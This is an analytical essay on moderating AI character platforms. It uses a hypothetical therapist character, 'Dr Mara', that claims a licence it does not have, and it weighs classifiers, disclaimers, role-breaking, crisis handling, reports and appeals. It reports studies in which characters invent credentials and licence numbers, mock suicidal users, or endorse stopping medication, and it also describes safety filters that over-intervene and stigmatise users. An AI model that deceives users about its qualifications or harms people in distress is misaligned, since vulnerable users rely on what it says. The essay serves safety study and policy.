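Human reviewers can recognise irony and consider a character as a whole, but they also disagree, even about fairly clear cases. In the *GPTRACKER* audit, the two reviewers agreed on about 82% of the GPTs in the hand-labelled sample and 86% of the later flags.

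Fiction makes this much worse. Three members of Rodriguez's team independently labelled 30 exchanges, half of which began with a direct request and half with a request framed as role-play or a story. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.83 for the direct requests and 0.13 for the fictional ones, and they dropped the fictional ones from the main study. Thirty exchanges is a small sample, but the result is discouraging for a character platform, where nearly every conversation is fictional. Reviewers would need a narrow question, such as whether the character claimed a licence when a user plainly asked, rather than a general instruction to look for deception.

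They would also need the test transcripts. A person who reads only Dr Mara's form has the same blind spot as the software.

If the reviewer has doubts, the platform could still publish the character with limits. Character.AI already has an "unlisted" setting, which keeps a character out of search but lets people with the link use it. The platform could also leave Dr Mara out of the results for mental health searches. Wei and colleagues suggest replacing the general notice that everything a character says is fiction with warnings that name the specific risk. For Dr Mara, the warning might be that the character may claim qualifications it doesn't have.

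Refusal is harder on creators, especially without an explanation. When OpenAI blocks a GPT, its creator can edit it and try again, keep it private, or in some cases appeal. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the creator can't edit the GPT while the appeal is open, so they have to choose between fixing the problem and disputing it.

In a forum thread called *GPT not included in GPT Store*, a creator with more than 30 GPTs complained that OpenAI had suddenly barred some of them from the store. One of them drew on public web documents. The creator had received only a generic email and didn't know which policy this GPT had broken. This is one person's account, and the GPT may have broken a rule, but creators can't fix a violation unless they know what it is.

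### The arithmetic of rare offenders

Even an accurate classifier produces many wrong flags when offenders are rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that 0.5% of Character.AI's 18 million characters, or 90,000, break the rule against posing as professionals. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other characters would produce 85,500 correct flags and 179,100 wrong ones.

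- It correctly flags 95% of 90,000, or 85,500 characters.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 17,910,000, or 179,100 characters.
- It misses 4,500 offenders.

Only 85,500 of the 264,600 flags are right, which is about 32%. In general, if p is the share of characters that break the rule, c the share of offenders caught and w the share of harmless characters wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

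Harmless characters outnumber offenders by 199 to 1 in this example, so the share of flags that are right depends far more on w than on c. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change that share, but cutting the wrong-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 83%.

The 0.5% falls between two rates found by reading listings in OpenAI's store, although those audits looked for other kinds of misuse. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen and colleagues confirmed 2,051 cases, or 0.27% of the GPTs they collected, and they cite an earlier manual review that found eight in 1,000 (0.8%). Their wrong-flag rate was only about 0.15%, much better than the 1% assumed here, but their cut-off also missed offenders. A false licence that appears only in conversation is also harder to detect from a listing than a GPT that advertises gambling tips.

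Having people review the flags would be less expensive than it might seem. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a five-minute human review costs about $1.25 in wages. At that rate, reviewing all 264,600 flags would cost about $330,000 and take 22,050 hours, or roughly a year's work for a dozen people. Reviewing all 18 million characters by hand would cost $22.5 million, a little less than the $24.7 million that Character.AI's app and business sold for at auction.

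Automated tests are far cheaper. The team spent $10.06 writing and judging the requests for all 782 GPTs, a little over a cent each. At that rate, testing 18 million characters would come to around $230,000, plus the cost of generating their replies.

The larger cost falls on the creators of the 179,100 harmless characters, who would have to wait for a decision or argue with one.

### Checking only the popular characters

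A platform can reduce the work by letting characters go public unchecked and reviewing them once they pass a certain amount of traffic. This avoids many reviews, because the median character has only 733 interactions. The table continues the invented example, with five minutes of human review for each flag.

| Characters checked | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Hours of review | Offenders not flagged |
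|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 million | 85,500 | 179,100 | 32% | 22,050 | 4,500 |
| Busiest half | 42,750 | 89,550 | 32% | 11,025 | 47,250 |
| Busiest 1%, if 0.5% break the rule | 855 | 1,791 | 32% | 221 | 89,145 |
| Busiest 1%, if 2% break the rule | 3,420 | 1,764 | 66% | 432 | 86,580 |

A popularity threshold reduces review hours, but it makes flags more accurate only if popular characters break the rule more often. The evidence from two studies is mixed, and neither measured false credentials. Wei and colleagues found that popular characters gave more unsafe answers on 13 of 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Rodriguez and colleagues found no meaningful link between a GPT's popularity and its compliance.

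The last column counts characters rather than conversations, so it probably overstates the harm. A character that breaks the rules but has no users does no harm, and the busiest 1% of characters probably account for a very large share of all chats. But checking characters only once they become busy leaves the first users of each one unprotected. If the threshold were 1,000 messages and a typical chat ran to 20, about 50 people could talk to Dr Mara before anyone checked her. A creator could also publish many copies of a character and keep each one below the threshold.

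A threshold therefore makes more sense for fantasy characters than for therapists. A platform could set it at zero for any character whose listing mentions a licensed profession and at a high number for the rest.

### Verified creators and private drafts

A platform could check who made a character instead of judging the character itself. To publish in OpenAI's store, a creator only had to verify a name, for instance through billing details, or prove that they owned a web domain. This doesn't establish whether the creator is qualified to practise medicine. Verifying identity doesn't seem to discourage misuse much either. In Shen and colleagues' data, 7.8% of builders of misused GPTs had linked a verified LinkedIn account, compared with 5.4% of other builders.

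Checking a professional licence would be more relevant, and US licensing boards keep public registers that make it feasible. But creators would lose their anonymity, which matters on a site where people write romance and fan fiction under usernames. Verification can also go wrong. In the forum thread *Unable to Publish GPT to Explore GPTs Marketplace Despite Complete Builder Profile*, a creator who had verified a domain still couldn't publish, and support hadn't answered two messages sent over several weeks.

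A licence check would also prove less than users might think. Even if a real psychiatrist had created Dr Mara, the model would still write the replies and could make up a licence number. A "verified" badge might make users trust the invented number more.

A rule with wider effects would reserve professional categories for approved creators, for example by letting only approved clinics or licensed practitioners publish a character as a psychiatrist. Few people would have to do the paperwork, but everyone else, including the writer of a hospital drama, would lose the category unless the platform kept a separate section for fiction. Dr Mara's creator could then choose the fiction section, so the platform would still have to test what the character says there.

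Keeping unreviewed characters private is the least restrictive of these options for people who create characters for their own use. Dr Mara's creator could keep talking to Dr Mara, knowing that no psychiatrist was involved. But Character.AI makes characters public by default, and a creator who wants an audience would have to wait for review.

The wait could be long if the rule covered every character. OpenAI's customers made more than three million GPTs in about two months, or some 50,000 a day. Reviewing that many by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 520 full-time reviewers. A platform could avoid most of the delay by publishing ordinary characters at once and holding back only those that present themselves as professionals or fail the licence question. Most creators would then notice no change, while Dr Mara's creator would wait for a few automated chats and perhaps a five-minute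 review.

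## Controlling what characters say in conversation

Dr Mara could pass every test before publication and still claim to hold a licence three hundred messages into a chat with someone who is ill. Only a check that runs during the conversation can stop that, and platforms have five main ones.

| Check | Where it sits | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform instructions | In the prompt, next to the creator's definition | Nothing. The model reads them before every reply |
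| Training | In the model itself | Nothing. It affects every reply |
| Reply classifier | Between the model and the user's screen | A score above a set threshold |
| Disclaimer | On the screen, outside the character's speech | Usually nothing. It is always there |
| Breaking role | In the reply, or in a message that replaces it | A sincere question, or signs of distress |

### Instructions from the platform

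The easiest check is to add a line to the company's standing text. With one edit, Character.AI could tell all 18 million characters that they are AIs, have no professional licence, and must admit this to a user who asks.

In *Stereotypically Yours*, a study of how AI companions portray race, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instructed two test chatbots to respond as a real person would and "Never break character or refer to yourself as an AI unless directly asked". They also told one of the chatbots not to invent, claim or imply any racial identity. If a user asked directly, it had to decline politely and move the conversation on.

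Neither instruction would quite work for Dr Mara. A user who asks about a Pennsylvania licence hasn't asked whether Dr Mara is an AI, so the "unless directly asked" exception might never apply. The ban on inventing an identity is closer to what a platform needs. But a real therapist might also refuse to discuss a licence, so Dr Mara has to deny having one instead of politely refusing to answer.

The instruction also has to cover the right claims. If it mentions only licences, the character can still claim a medical degree, UK registration and seven years in practice, as Emilie did. But a ban on all such claims would also stop the surgeon in the hospital drama from saying they went to medical school.

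Even a well-worded instruction from the platform may not work every time. It is supposed to override the character's definition, but both are text in the same prompt, and a model gives one more weight than the other only because it was trained to. The Consumer Federation's "Trauma therapist" claimed a licence although its creator had written that it was unlicensed. A platform's instruction might carry more weight than a creator's, but the therapist case is a reason to test it.

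### Training the model

A company can also train the model to answer the licence question truthfully. It would collect many versions of the question, put to many kinds of character, and pair a truthful answer to each with an invented one. Training then makes the truthful answer more probable. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* proposes, but doesn't test, something similar for harmful replies in general, using replies that a grading model marked as harmful as the rejected half of each pair.

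This training would conflict with the training Meta used to make characters follow their creators' instructions. If a creator has written "licensed psychiatrist", the truthful answer breaks those instructions, and Meta's annotators would have tagged it as a fault unless the company had made an exception for credentials. The training may also fail in cases its examples left out, such as a rarer profession or another language. Meta would have to check again with each new model.

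The benchmark by Wei and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much less safe character platforms are than general-purpose models. They took their questions from SALAD-Bench, an existing safety test, and opened a new chat for each one. They asked every question twice in a row because some characters open with a fixed reply and some platforms cut answers short. A grading model scored the combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as unsafe.

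The 16 platforms had an average unsafe rate of 65.1%, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Platform rates ranged from just under 39% (LoveScape) to about 80% (Joyland), and Character.AI had the third lowest. Every general-purpose model scored below 25%. Characters also refused less often, and on most platforms refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers than for most general-purpose models.

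Wei and colleagues suspect that training for role-play and looser conversation weakens the underlying model's safety training. But they compared finished products, so they couldn't separate the effects of training from those of prompts and filters. The general-purpose models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now.

The benchmark did not measure whether characters claimed false credentials, so a character could answer all 5,000 questions safely and still tell a user that it was a licensed psychiatrist.

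### Chai's framework of 2023

Chai made an early attempt to combine several of these checks. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on GPT-J 6B, a small open model with extra training on novels. Chai trained it further to give safer replies. Before releasing a new character, the company fed it thousands of logged conversations, ran a classifier over its responses, and discarded the character if the results looked unsafe. Chai also logged all conversations so that staff could review them and trace any reply a user flagged.

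The company measured success with a single number:

s = (words on a list of unsafe words) / (all words in that day's conversations)

The list covered hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. Chai had about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or around a billion words a day. The share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, which Lu and colleagues took as evidence that the model was safe to deploy.

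That conclusion doesn't follow from this measure. The reply "Yes, I'm licensed in Pennsylvania. My licence number is PX20417" contains no listed words, so it gets a perfect score. A careful reply to a suicidal user could score worse, because it might have to mention self-harm. The share could also fall because users changed what they typed. Chai's framework is now mainly of historical interest, but the same problem affects any platform that reports only how much offensive language it has removed.

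### Filtering each reply

A reply classifier is a second program that scores the model's draft before the user sees it. If the score is above a threshold, the platform can have the model write another draft or show a fixed message instead. The classifier needs the preceding conversation as well as the draft. Dr Mara's false claim might be just the word "Yes", which is meaningless without the user's question, and distinguishing her from the surgeon in the drama requires even more of the chat.

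In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called CompanionGuard for conversations with AI companions. They simulated conversations, and from each one that went wrong they made an unsafe example ending at the first bad reply and a safe example ending one reply earlier. They trained the classifier on 16,846 examples and tested it on another 857. The rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores they report.

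| Classifier | Unsafe examples caught (of 528) | Safe examples wrongly flagged (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier | 23% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the researchers' policy | 46% | 19% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model, given the same policy | 94% | 73% |

The classifiers that caught more harmful replies also raised more false alarms. At its measured rate, CompanionGuard would block 54 of every 200 harmless replies, which no role-play platform could tolerate. The rate in actual use would probably be much lower, because the safe examples in the test came from conversations that were about to go wrong and were unusually hard to judge. But a platform would still have to raise the threshold for blocking and miss more harmful replies.

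CompanionGuard has 13 categories of harm, such as manipulation, control and misinformation, but none for false credentials. Its F1 score for misinformation, the closest category, was 0.86, compared with 0.24 for disregard of the user, which suggests that false statements are easier to detect than coldness. Ren and Ebrahimi (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, found a similar divide when 20 language models judged 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Some models detected explicit harm effectively, but the models were limited at detecting implicit harm. A classifier could easily miss Emilie's "within my remit as a Doctor", which is a less explicit claim than an invented licence number.

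A classifier for false credentials alone might do better than these general ones. It would only have to detect when a character claims to be licensed, registered or qualified, and then whether the user had asked sincerely. The second step is harder, and the platform could skip it by treating every doubtful case as sincere, though this would interrupt some stories.

Filters can also act too late. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, describe a simulated conversation on Character.AI in which a user discussed plans for suicide from early on. The platform's content filter interrupted only at turn 18, and at turn 19 the character carried on as before. This is one conversation, but the weakness is general. Blocking a reply does not change the messages that led up to it, and if those stay in the prompt, the model is likely to continue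 the same scene.

### Disclaimers

Character.AI says every chat carries a notice that the character isn't real. After Pennsylvania sued, a company spokesperson said the disclaimers already warned users that characters "should be treated as fiction", as White reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*. Whether the disclaimers help the company in court is a separate question from whether they work on users.

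When Dr Mara claims a licence, the claim contradicts the notice on the same screen. Many users may well believe the character. The notice was there before the conversation started, and it looks the same in a chat with a pirate character. Someone who has seen it in dozens of chats has probably stopped reading it. Dr Mara's claim, by contrast, answers the user's own question and includes a number that the user could look up.

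The notice also doesn't address some important beliefs, such as the assumption that a psychiatrist checked the character's advice. And if everything a character says is fiction, that includes any suicide helpline number it gives. Users have to work out which statements are about the real world, and this can be difficult. One participant interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) described AI companions that told users they had "unlocked" secret features of the app that didn't exist.

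Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. They argue that warnings about heavy use assume a rational person who will stop once informed, whereas companies design these products to keep people emotionally involved. The interviews fit that argument, since several participants described the risks clearly but carried on, and one regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model. But this is evidence about attachment, and a person who is unable to give up a character can still know that it has no medical degree.

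Disclaimers do have the clear advantage of not interrupting users. A participant in the same study preferred the fixed medical and legal notices in Google's Gemini to interventions that changed the tone of a conversation.

An experiment could measure what the notice does to users' beliefs. Researchers would show people the same false claim from the same character and randomly vary the notice:

- no notice;
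- the general notice that characters are fiction;
- a notice that the character has no professional licence;
- the same notice, shown only when the character mentions a credential.

The researchers would then ask who believed the claim and, if possible, record who acted on the character's advice. Suppose 20% of people believed it without a notice. To detect a fall to 15%, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group (for 80% power at the 5% significance level), which is a small number for a platform with 20 million monthly users. A platform could also vary the notice and follow up on false claims its characters were already making, so it wouldn't need to stage any.

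The last version in the list seems the most promising, because it contradicts the claim when the user reads it. But it depends on a classifier to spot the claim, so it would fail whenever the classifier did.

### Breaking role for a sincere question

A character that plays a doctor will sometimes lie if it stays in role, because no real doctor is involved. A platform can resolve this by having the character step out of role for one message. If a user asks a character called Dr Mara whether she is licensed, the character could reply that it is an AI with no licence, that the company may keep the chat, and that the story can continue if the user wants.

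The platform can leave that reply to the model or write it in advance. The model can fit its answer to the conversation, but it might invent a licence. A fixed message avoids that risk, but it appears only if the software recognises the question, and users don't always ask directly. Emilie first claimed to be a doctor when answering a question about an assessment, and a detector tuned to the word "licence" would have missed that question.

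The correction also has to last through a long chat. Dr Mara's admission could drop out of the prompt while the word "psychiatrist" stays in it. A platform could prevent this by automatically keeping the admission in the prompt for every later reply.

Most users lose little immersion, although a novelist whose heroine questions a fake doctor might find the fiction interrupted more often than they'd like.

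### Breaking role for a user in distress

A user in crisis may never ask whether the character is real, so the platform has to look for signs of distress. The evidence on this is stronger than the evidence on false credentials, but it is discouraging.

Liao, Lim and colleagues ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six users who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. On Character.AI, the simulated users talked to therapist, best friend and bully characters. The researchers also tested Replika and four general-purpose assistants. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or taking the place of professional care.

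| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did no better than the bully character, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. When users were thinking about suicide, the companion apps referred them to help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose assistants. When users were planning suicide, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

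Detecting the danger wasn't enough to prevent harm. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. In one conversation, Character.AI's therapist mocked a user who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts, although GPT-5.4 judged that the character had recognised the risk. A platform therefore needs to control what the character says next, which supports using a fixed message with a helpline number.

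These results have some weaknesses. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but the validation didn't cover GPT-5.4's labels for individual replies. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", which is the category closest to professional impersonation. None of the nine categories covers a false licence.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* looked at a wider range of problems. Its nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community. Before the 25 risky scenarios began, they built a history with each companion through small talk. GPT-5 then labelled each reply as harmful or not, given the scenario and the message before it.

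On Replika, 15.2% of 1,674 replies were harmful, compared with 35.7% of 1,586 on Character.AI. Most of the harm came from sympathetic replies rather than hostile ones. Replika supported or echoed the user in 91% of its replies. It set a boundary or refused in only 23 (1.4%), none of which were harmful. When a simulated user on Character.AI said they intended to do something dangerous, 60.3% of the supportive replies were harmful.

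The exact rates are uncertain. The researcher who checked GPT-5's labels on 250 exchanges agreed with 86.8% of them, but if about 15% of replies are harmful, labeling every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time. The sample size suggests that the exchanges came from Replika, so people may not have checked GPT-5's labels for Character.AI, where the reported rate is higher.

The study also found no harmful replies from Replika in its scenario on active suicidal thoughts, whereas Liao, Lim and colleagues found many in theirs. The two teams used different scripts and definitions of harm, which evidently affect the results a great deal. The Character.AI test included no therapist and did not measure false credentials.

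Stepping in too readily can also harm users. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed had triggered OpenAI's safety system, which changed the tone of the reply and put a blue badge at the bottom. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," said the participant, who compared the experience to a punishment. Another described filters that reacted to harmless conversations about female sexual health. The first complaint was about OpenAI, not a character platform, and interviews with 20 volunteers from Reddit communities can't show how common the experience is. But a user who feels punished for mentioning sadness may stop mentioning it, and the benchmarks don't count that as harm.

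The complaint was mostly about tone and loss of control. A platform could respond by keeping the character's warmth, adding the helpline number, and letting the conversation continue. If a user is planning suicide, the platform should accept the risk of offending them.

### One false claim in a thousand

Small error rates add up in a long relationship. Suppose that a character falsely claims a licence in one reply out of 1,000, and that a user receives 200 replies from it over a few months. As with repeated test chats, the chance that no reply contains a false claim is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the probability of at least one is

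1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

So about 18% of such relationships would include a false claim, even though 99.9% of replies were fine.

The formula assumes that replies are independent, so each has the same 0.1% chance whatever came before it. But in a real conversation, once Dr Mara has claimed a licence, the claim is part of the model's input, so she is more likely to repeat it.

Liao, Li and colleagues provide a rough test of the assumption that replies fail independently. They ran 1,300 simulated situations on ten models, in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven, which is less than independence would predict. GPT-4o mini, for example, failed in 16.9% of one-turn conversations. If its replies were independent, it would have failed in about 73% of seven-turn conversations, but it failed in 49.8%. The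 comparison is inexact because the simulated user had to fit all the pressure into one message in the shortest conversations.

Users also differ in what they ask. Suppose that only 5% of them ever ask about credentials, and that all the false claims occur in their chats. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but the rate for these users is one in 50. The share of all relationships with a false claim then falls from 18% to about 5%, but the probability rises to 98% for the users who ask, who are also the most likely to care about the answer.

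A classifier that caught 74% of false claims would reduce the original 18% to about 5% if its misses were random. But they may not be random, and a classifier that can't recognise a particular way of claiming a licence won't protect a user whose character always words the claim that way.

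## Reports, removals and appeals compared with moderation of ordinary posts

When the earlier checks miss a false licence, the platform usually finds out only if someone reports it. Social media companies have long handled reports in much the same way. A user flags a post, a moderator reads the same post, and the company keeps or removes it. The person who posted it can often appeal. This system works poorly for Dr Mara because the moderator who opens her listing may find nothing wrong with it.

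| Stage | Ordinary post | Character |
|---|---|---|
| What the moderator reviews | A fixed text, image or video | A definition, plus replies that differ from chat to chat |
| Who sees the harm | Anyone who comes across the post | Usually one user, in a private chat |
| Evidence in a report | The post itself | At best, the message and the chat around it |
| Finding copies | Software can match the same file | A new name or new wording can produce the same character |
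| What removal destroys | The post and its comments | The character, and possibly every user's chats with it |
| Who gets the strike | The person who posted it | The creator or the user, even if the model wrote the reply |
| What an appeal decides | Whether the post broke the rules | Whether the definition did, which doesn't settle what the model will write next |

### Who would report Dr Mara

Suppose each viewer of a post that breaks the rules has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it. If 5,000 people see the post, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Dr Mara's false answer has a single reader, so the chance of a report is 0.1%. A popular character may give false answers to thousands of people, and some of them will complain, but each report concerns a different conversation.

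The real chance of a report is probably lower still, because a user who thinks the licence number is real has no reason to report the character. So a platform can't conclude from a low number of reports that it has few fake therapists.

Character.AI's ban on seeking medical advice may also discourage reporting, because a user who reports what Dr Mara said about medication gives the company evidence that they broke the ban.

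### One report, from complaint to decision

Suppose the user looks up PX20417, finds no such licence, and reports Dr Mara. The report needs to identify the message as well as the character. Some services already allow this. Tappytoon's *How can I report a message in the Character Chat?* tells users of its comics app to tap an icon next to the message. The game Fortnite has a "Conversational AI" category for reports about its AI characters, according to Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*

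The moderator also needs the rest of the chat, because safeguards that seem to work at the start can fail later. In tests that the Consumer Federation of America published in January 2026, characters at first discouraged the researcher from stopping medication abruptly, but two of them later supported tapering off antidepressants and wrote a personalised plan for it.

A screenshot isn't enough to judge a report, because it can leave out what the user contributed. The user might have asked Dr Mara to pretend to have a licence, or saved a persona that mentions one. The company can check its own record of the prompt and the reply, but then an employee reads a private conversation about someone's depression. The company should disclose this on the report form and ask for consent.

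Asking Dr Mara the question again is a poor substitute for that record, because she might answer truthfully the second time and the moderator might then reject a valid report.

If the record shows that the character made the claim, the right decision depends on where the claim came from. If the creator wrote "licensed in Pennsylvania, number PX20417" in the Definition field, the case is much like an ordinary post, and the platform can remove the character or require an edit, and give the creator a strike. If the user set up the claim as part of a game, nobody has been deceived and the moderator can close the report.

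The example is a hard case because the character's definition mentions a psychiatrist but no licence. The creator hasn't broken a rule against credential claims, and probably never saw the reply. A standard moderation form offers only "breaks the rules" and "doesn't break the rules". Both are bad answers here, because the first deletes a permitted character and leaves the same fault in every other therapist character on that model, while the second lets Dr Mara repeat the claim.

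The platform should instead uphold the report and clear the creator. It can hide Dr Mara from search, correct the model or its instructions, and ask about her licence again in many new chats before relisting her. It should also tell the user that Dr Mara has no licence and that no doctor checked her advice. This correction probably matters more to the user than the removal, because they may still be following that advice.

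A creator who presents a character as a psychiatrist is arguably partly responsible when it claims to be one, especially if the creator learns about the false answers and doesn't change the character's definition. Even so, a warning with a suggested edit, such as a line telling the character to deny having a licence, would be a fairer first step than a strike.

### Strikes, appeals and lost chats

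On ordinary platforms, the strike goes to whoever uploaded the content. Streamable's *How can I appeal a ban*, for example, says users get at least one strike for uploading a video that breaks its rules, even by accident.

Character.AI has sometimes punished the person chatting based on what its model produced. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companion services to answer questions about July to September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI banned or suspended users when its model produced new child sexual abuse material in response to their prompts, but not when the company detected references to such material in the prompts alone.

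Punishing users is defensible for abuse material, at least where they were trying to get it. If the same approach were applied when a character falsely claims a licence, it would punish a patient for asking a question.

Appeals have a similar problem. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* says that, in general, only the account holder can request information about decisions and appeals on their account. For Dr Mara, that would be the creator, who could win an appeal by showing that the definition was harmless. The platform would then restore a character that still claims a licence, and the user who received the false answer would have no part in the appeal.

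Removing a character also affects the other users who chat with it. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reported that in March 2025 a character the company was taking down still appeared in the app but gave an error message when a user opened a chat. Nastia's *Character.AI Bots Deleted in Mass Moderation Wave (February 2026)* (2026) describes a user whose whole list of chats was tagged "Moderated". Nastia runs a competing app and has an interest in the story, but the complaint is plausible.

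People who are attached to a character may feel its removal as a loss. A platform could stop new messages while letting users read and download the old ones. Users of therapist characters will also need their old chats as evidence if they want to complain to a regulator.

Chai has used a milder measure. It told eSafety that it removed characters that its classifiers flagged as inappropriate for children from its public feed and default search. This lets existing users keep access to a character, but in Dr Mara's case they are the ones who may already believe she has a licence.

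### Characters of dead teenagers

The best-documented removals are of characters based on real people. In October 2024, Drew Crecente received a phone alert about a Character.AI character with the name and photo of his daughter Jennifer, whose ex-boyfriend killed her in 2006. Her uncle wrote about it on X, and the company announced the character's removal the same day, according to NDTV. The character had received 69 inquiries from users. The Daily Dot reported that Jennifer's father demanded that the company block any attempt to recreate her.

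Later that month, journalists found characters of two British teenagers who had died, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly had taken her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers had murdered Brianna when she was 16. Character.AI deleted the characters after being alerted to them, according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*.

Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI character, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Five months later she found a character based on her son, and her lawyers found several more with what they called a simple search. The company removed them and told Nolan that it moderated characters "proactively and in response to user reports".

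In each case a relative, a lawyer or a journalist found the character before the company acted. We can't infer from these cases how often Character.AI finds such characters itself, because successful moderation rarely makes the news. But we could have expected a company that searched proactively to look for the name of a dead boy whose mother was suing it.

These families could also identify the character as an impersonation from its name and photograph before anyone chatted with it, while the equivalent evidence against Dr Mara appears only in conversation.

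### How soon removed characters return

Nobody seems to have measured this properly. The closest evidence comes from journalists who searched Character.AI again some months after a removal.

In December 2024, Futurism sent Character.AI examples of characters based on school shooters, and the company deleted them. In March 2026, a quick keyword search found characters based on several of the same killers. One account had 24 characters modelled on real mass killers. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive".

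A character called "Bestie Epstein", based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, had logged more than 3,000 conversations before a reporter flagged it in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism said that Character.AI then removed the characters the Bureau had flagged. Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* reports that the site had Epstein characters again by March 2026, and that the Bureau had also flagged fake doctors.

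The gaps of 15 months and five months reflect when someone next checked, so they don't measure how quickly the characters returned. New copies could have appeared within an hour. Some characters may have been there all along, since the company seems to have deleted only those on the journalists' lists. A proper test would cost very little and would involve searching for the same names and close variants every day after a removal and recording the first match.

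Matching software helps detect some copies. Character.AI told eSafety that it used PhotoDNA, which compares uploaded images with known child abuse images. Similar software could recognise a killer's photograph. Futurism reported that CNN had found a character that used a real selfie taken by the Uvalde school shooter. But Dr Mara has no famous face or name. If the platform blocks "Dr Mara", her creator can publish "Dr Maria" with the same instructions, and the new character will give much the same replies.

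### What Disney could do that a licensing board can't

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Disney was worried about money and lasting damage to its brand, and that the letter cited research on "grooming and sexual exploitation" by characters on the platform. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reported that Disney also complained that users might wrongly think it had licensed the characters. Character.AI removed the Disney characters, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*.

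Removals can miss characters, as an earlier case shows. In late 2024 Character.AI deleted many characters, some with millions of chats, from Harry Potter, Game of Thrones and other series to which Warner Bros. Discovery holds film rights. Dupré, in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*, found that most characters named "Sirius Black" were gone, but "Sirius Orion Black" still worked and "Husband Snape" remained. The company cited copyright law and its own policies but wouldn't say whether Warner had asked for the removals.

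Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a hosting service a formal notice that identifies the work and the copy. A service that promptly removes the copy can avoid paying damages for it, and the person who uploaded it can send a counter-notice. It is unclear whether this law requires a platform to remove a chatbot that imitates a copyrighted character. Disney still got chatbots that imitated its characters removed, and the threat of an expensive lawsuit presumably helped.

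Licensing boards and patients have no comparable procedure. A patient can use the ordinary report button or complain to a regulator. Pennsylvania had an investigator talk to the character Emilie and then went to court.

This gap is strange because a false licence is often easier to check than a copyright claim. A board can look up the licence number PX20417 in its register within minutes, whereas a judge may have to decide whether a character infringes copyright. A formal notice from a board could contain a link to the character, the exact claim and the result of the register search. The platform would then have a fixed time to investigate and reply.

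But the notice shouldn't trigger automatic removal, because deleting one character solves very little if the model invented the number. The board needs to know whether the claim came from the character's definition or the model, and what the company has done about other characters that might make the same claim.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out the procedure that Character.AI's users mostly lack. It has three parts that matter here:

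- **Notice.** Article 16 requires hosting services to assess and respond to notices of illegal content, as Automattic's *EU Notices of Illegal Content* explains.
- **Reasons.** Article 17 requires a host to give specific reasons when it restricts content that someone has provided.
- **Appeal.** Article 20 gives a right of appeal both to the person whose content the platform moderated and to the person who reported it, according to Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals*. Small companies are generally exempt from this article.

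Letting the person who reported appeal is especially useful in the Dr Mara case, because it allows the deceived user to challenge the platform's decision, which account-holder appeals don't. Discord, a chat service, gives users covered by the Act six months to appeal and puts an appeal link in the violation notice.

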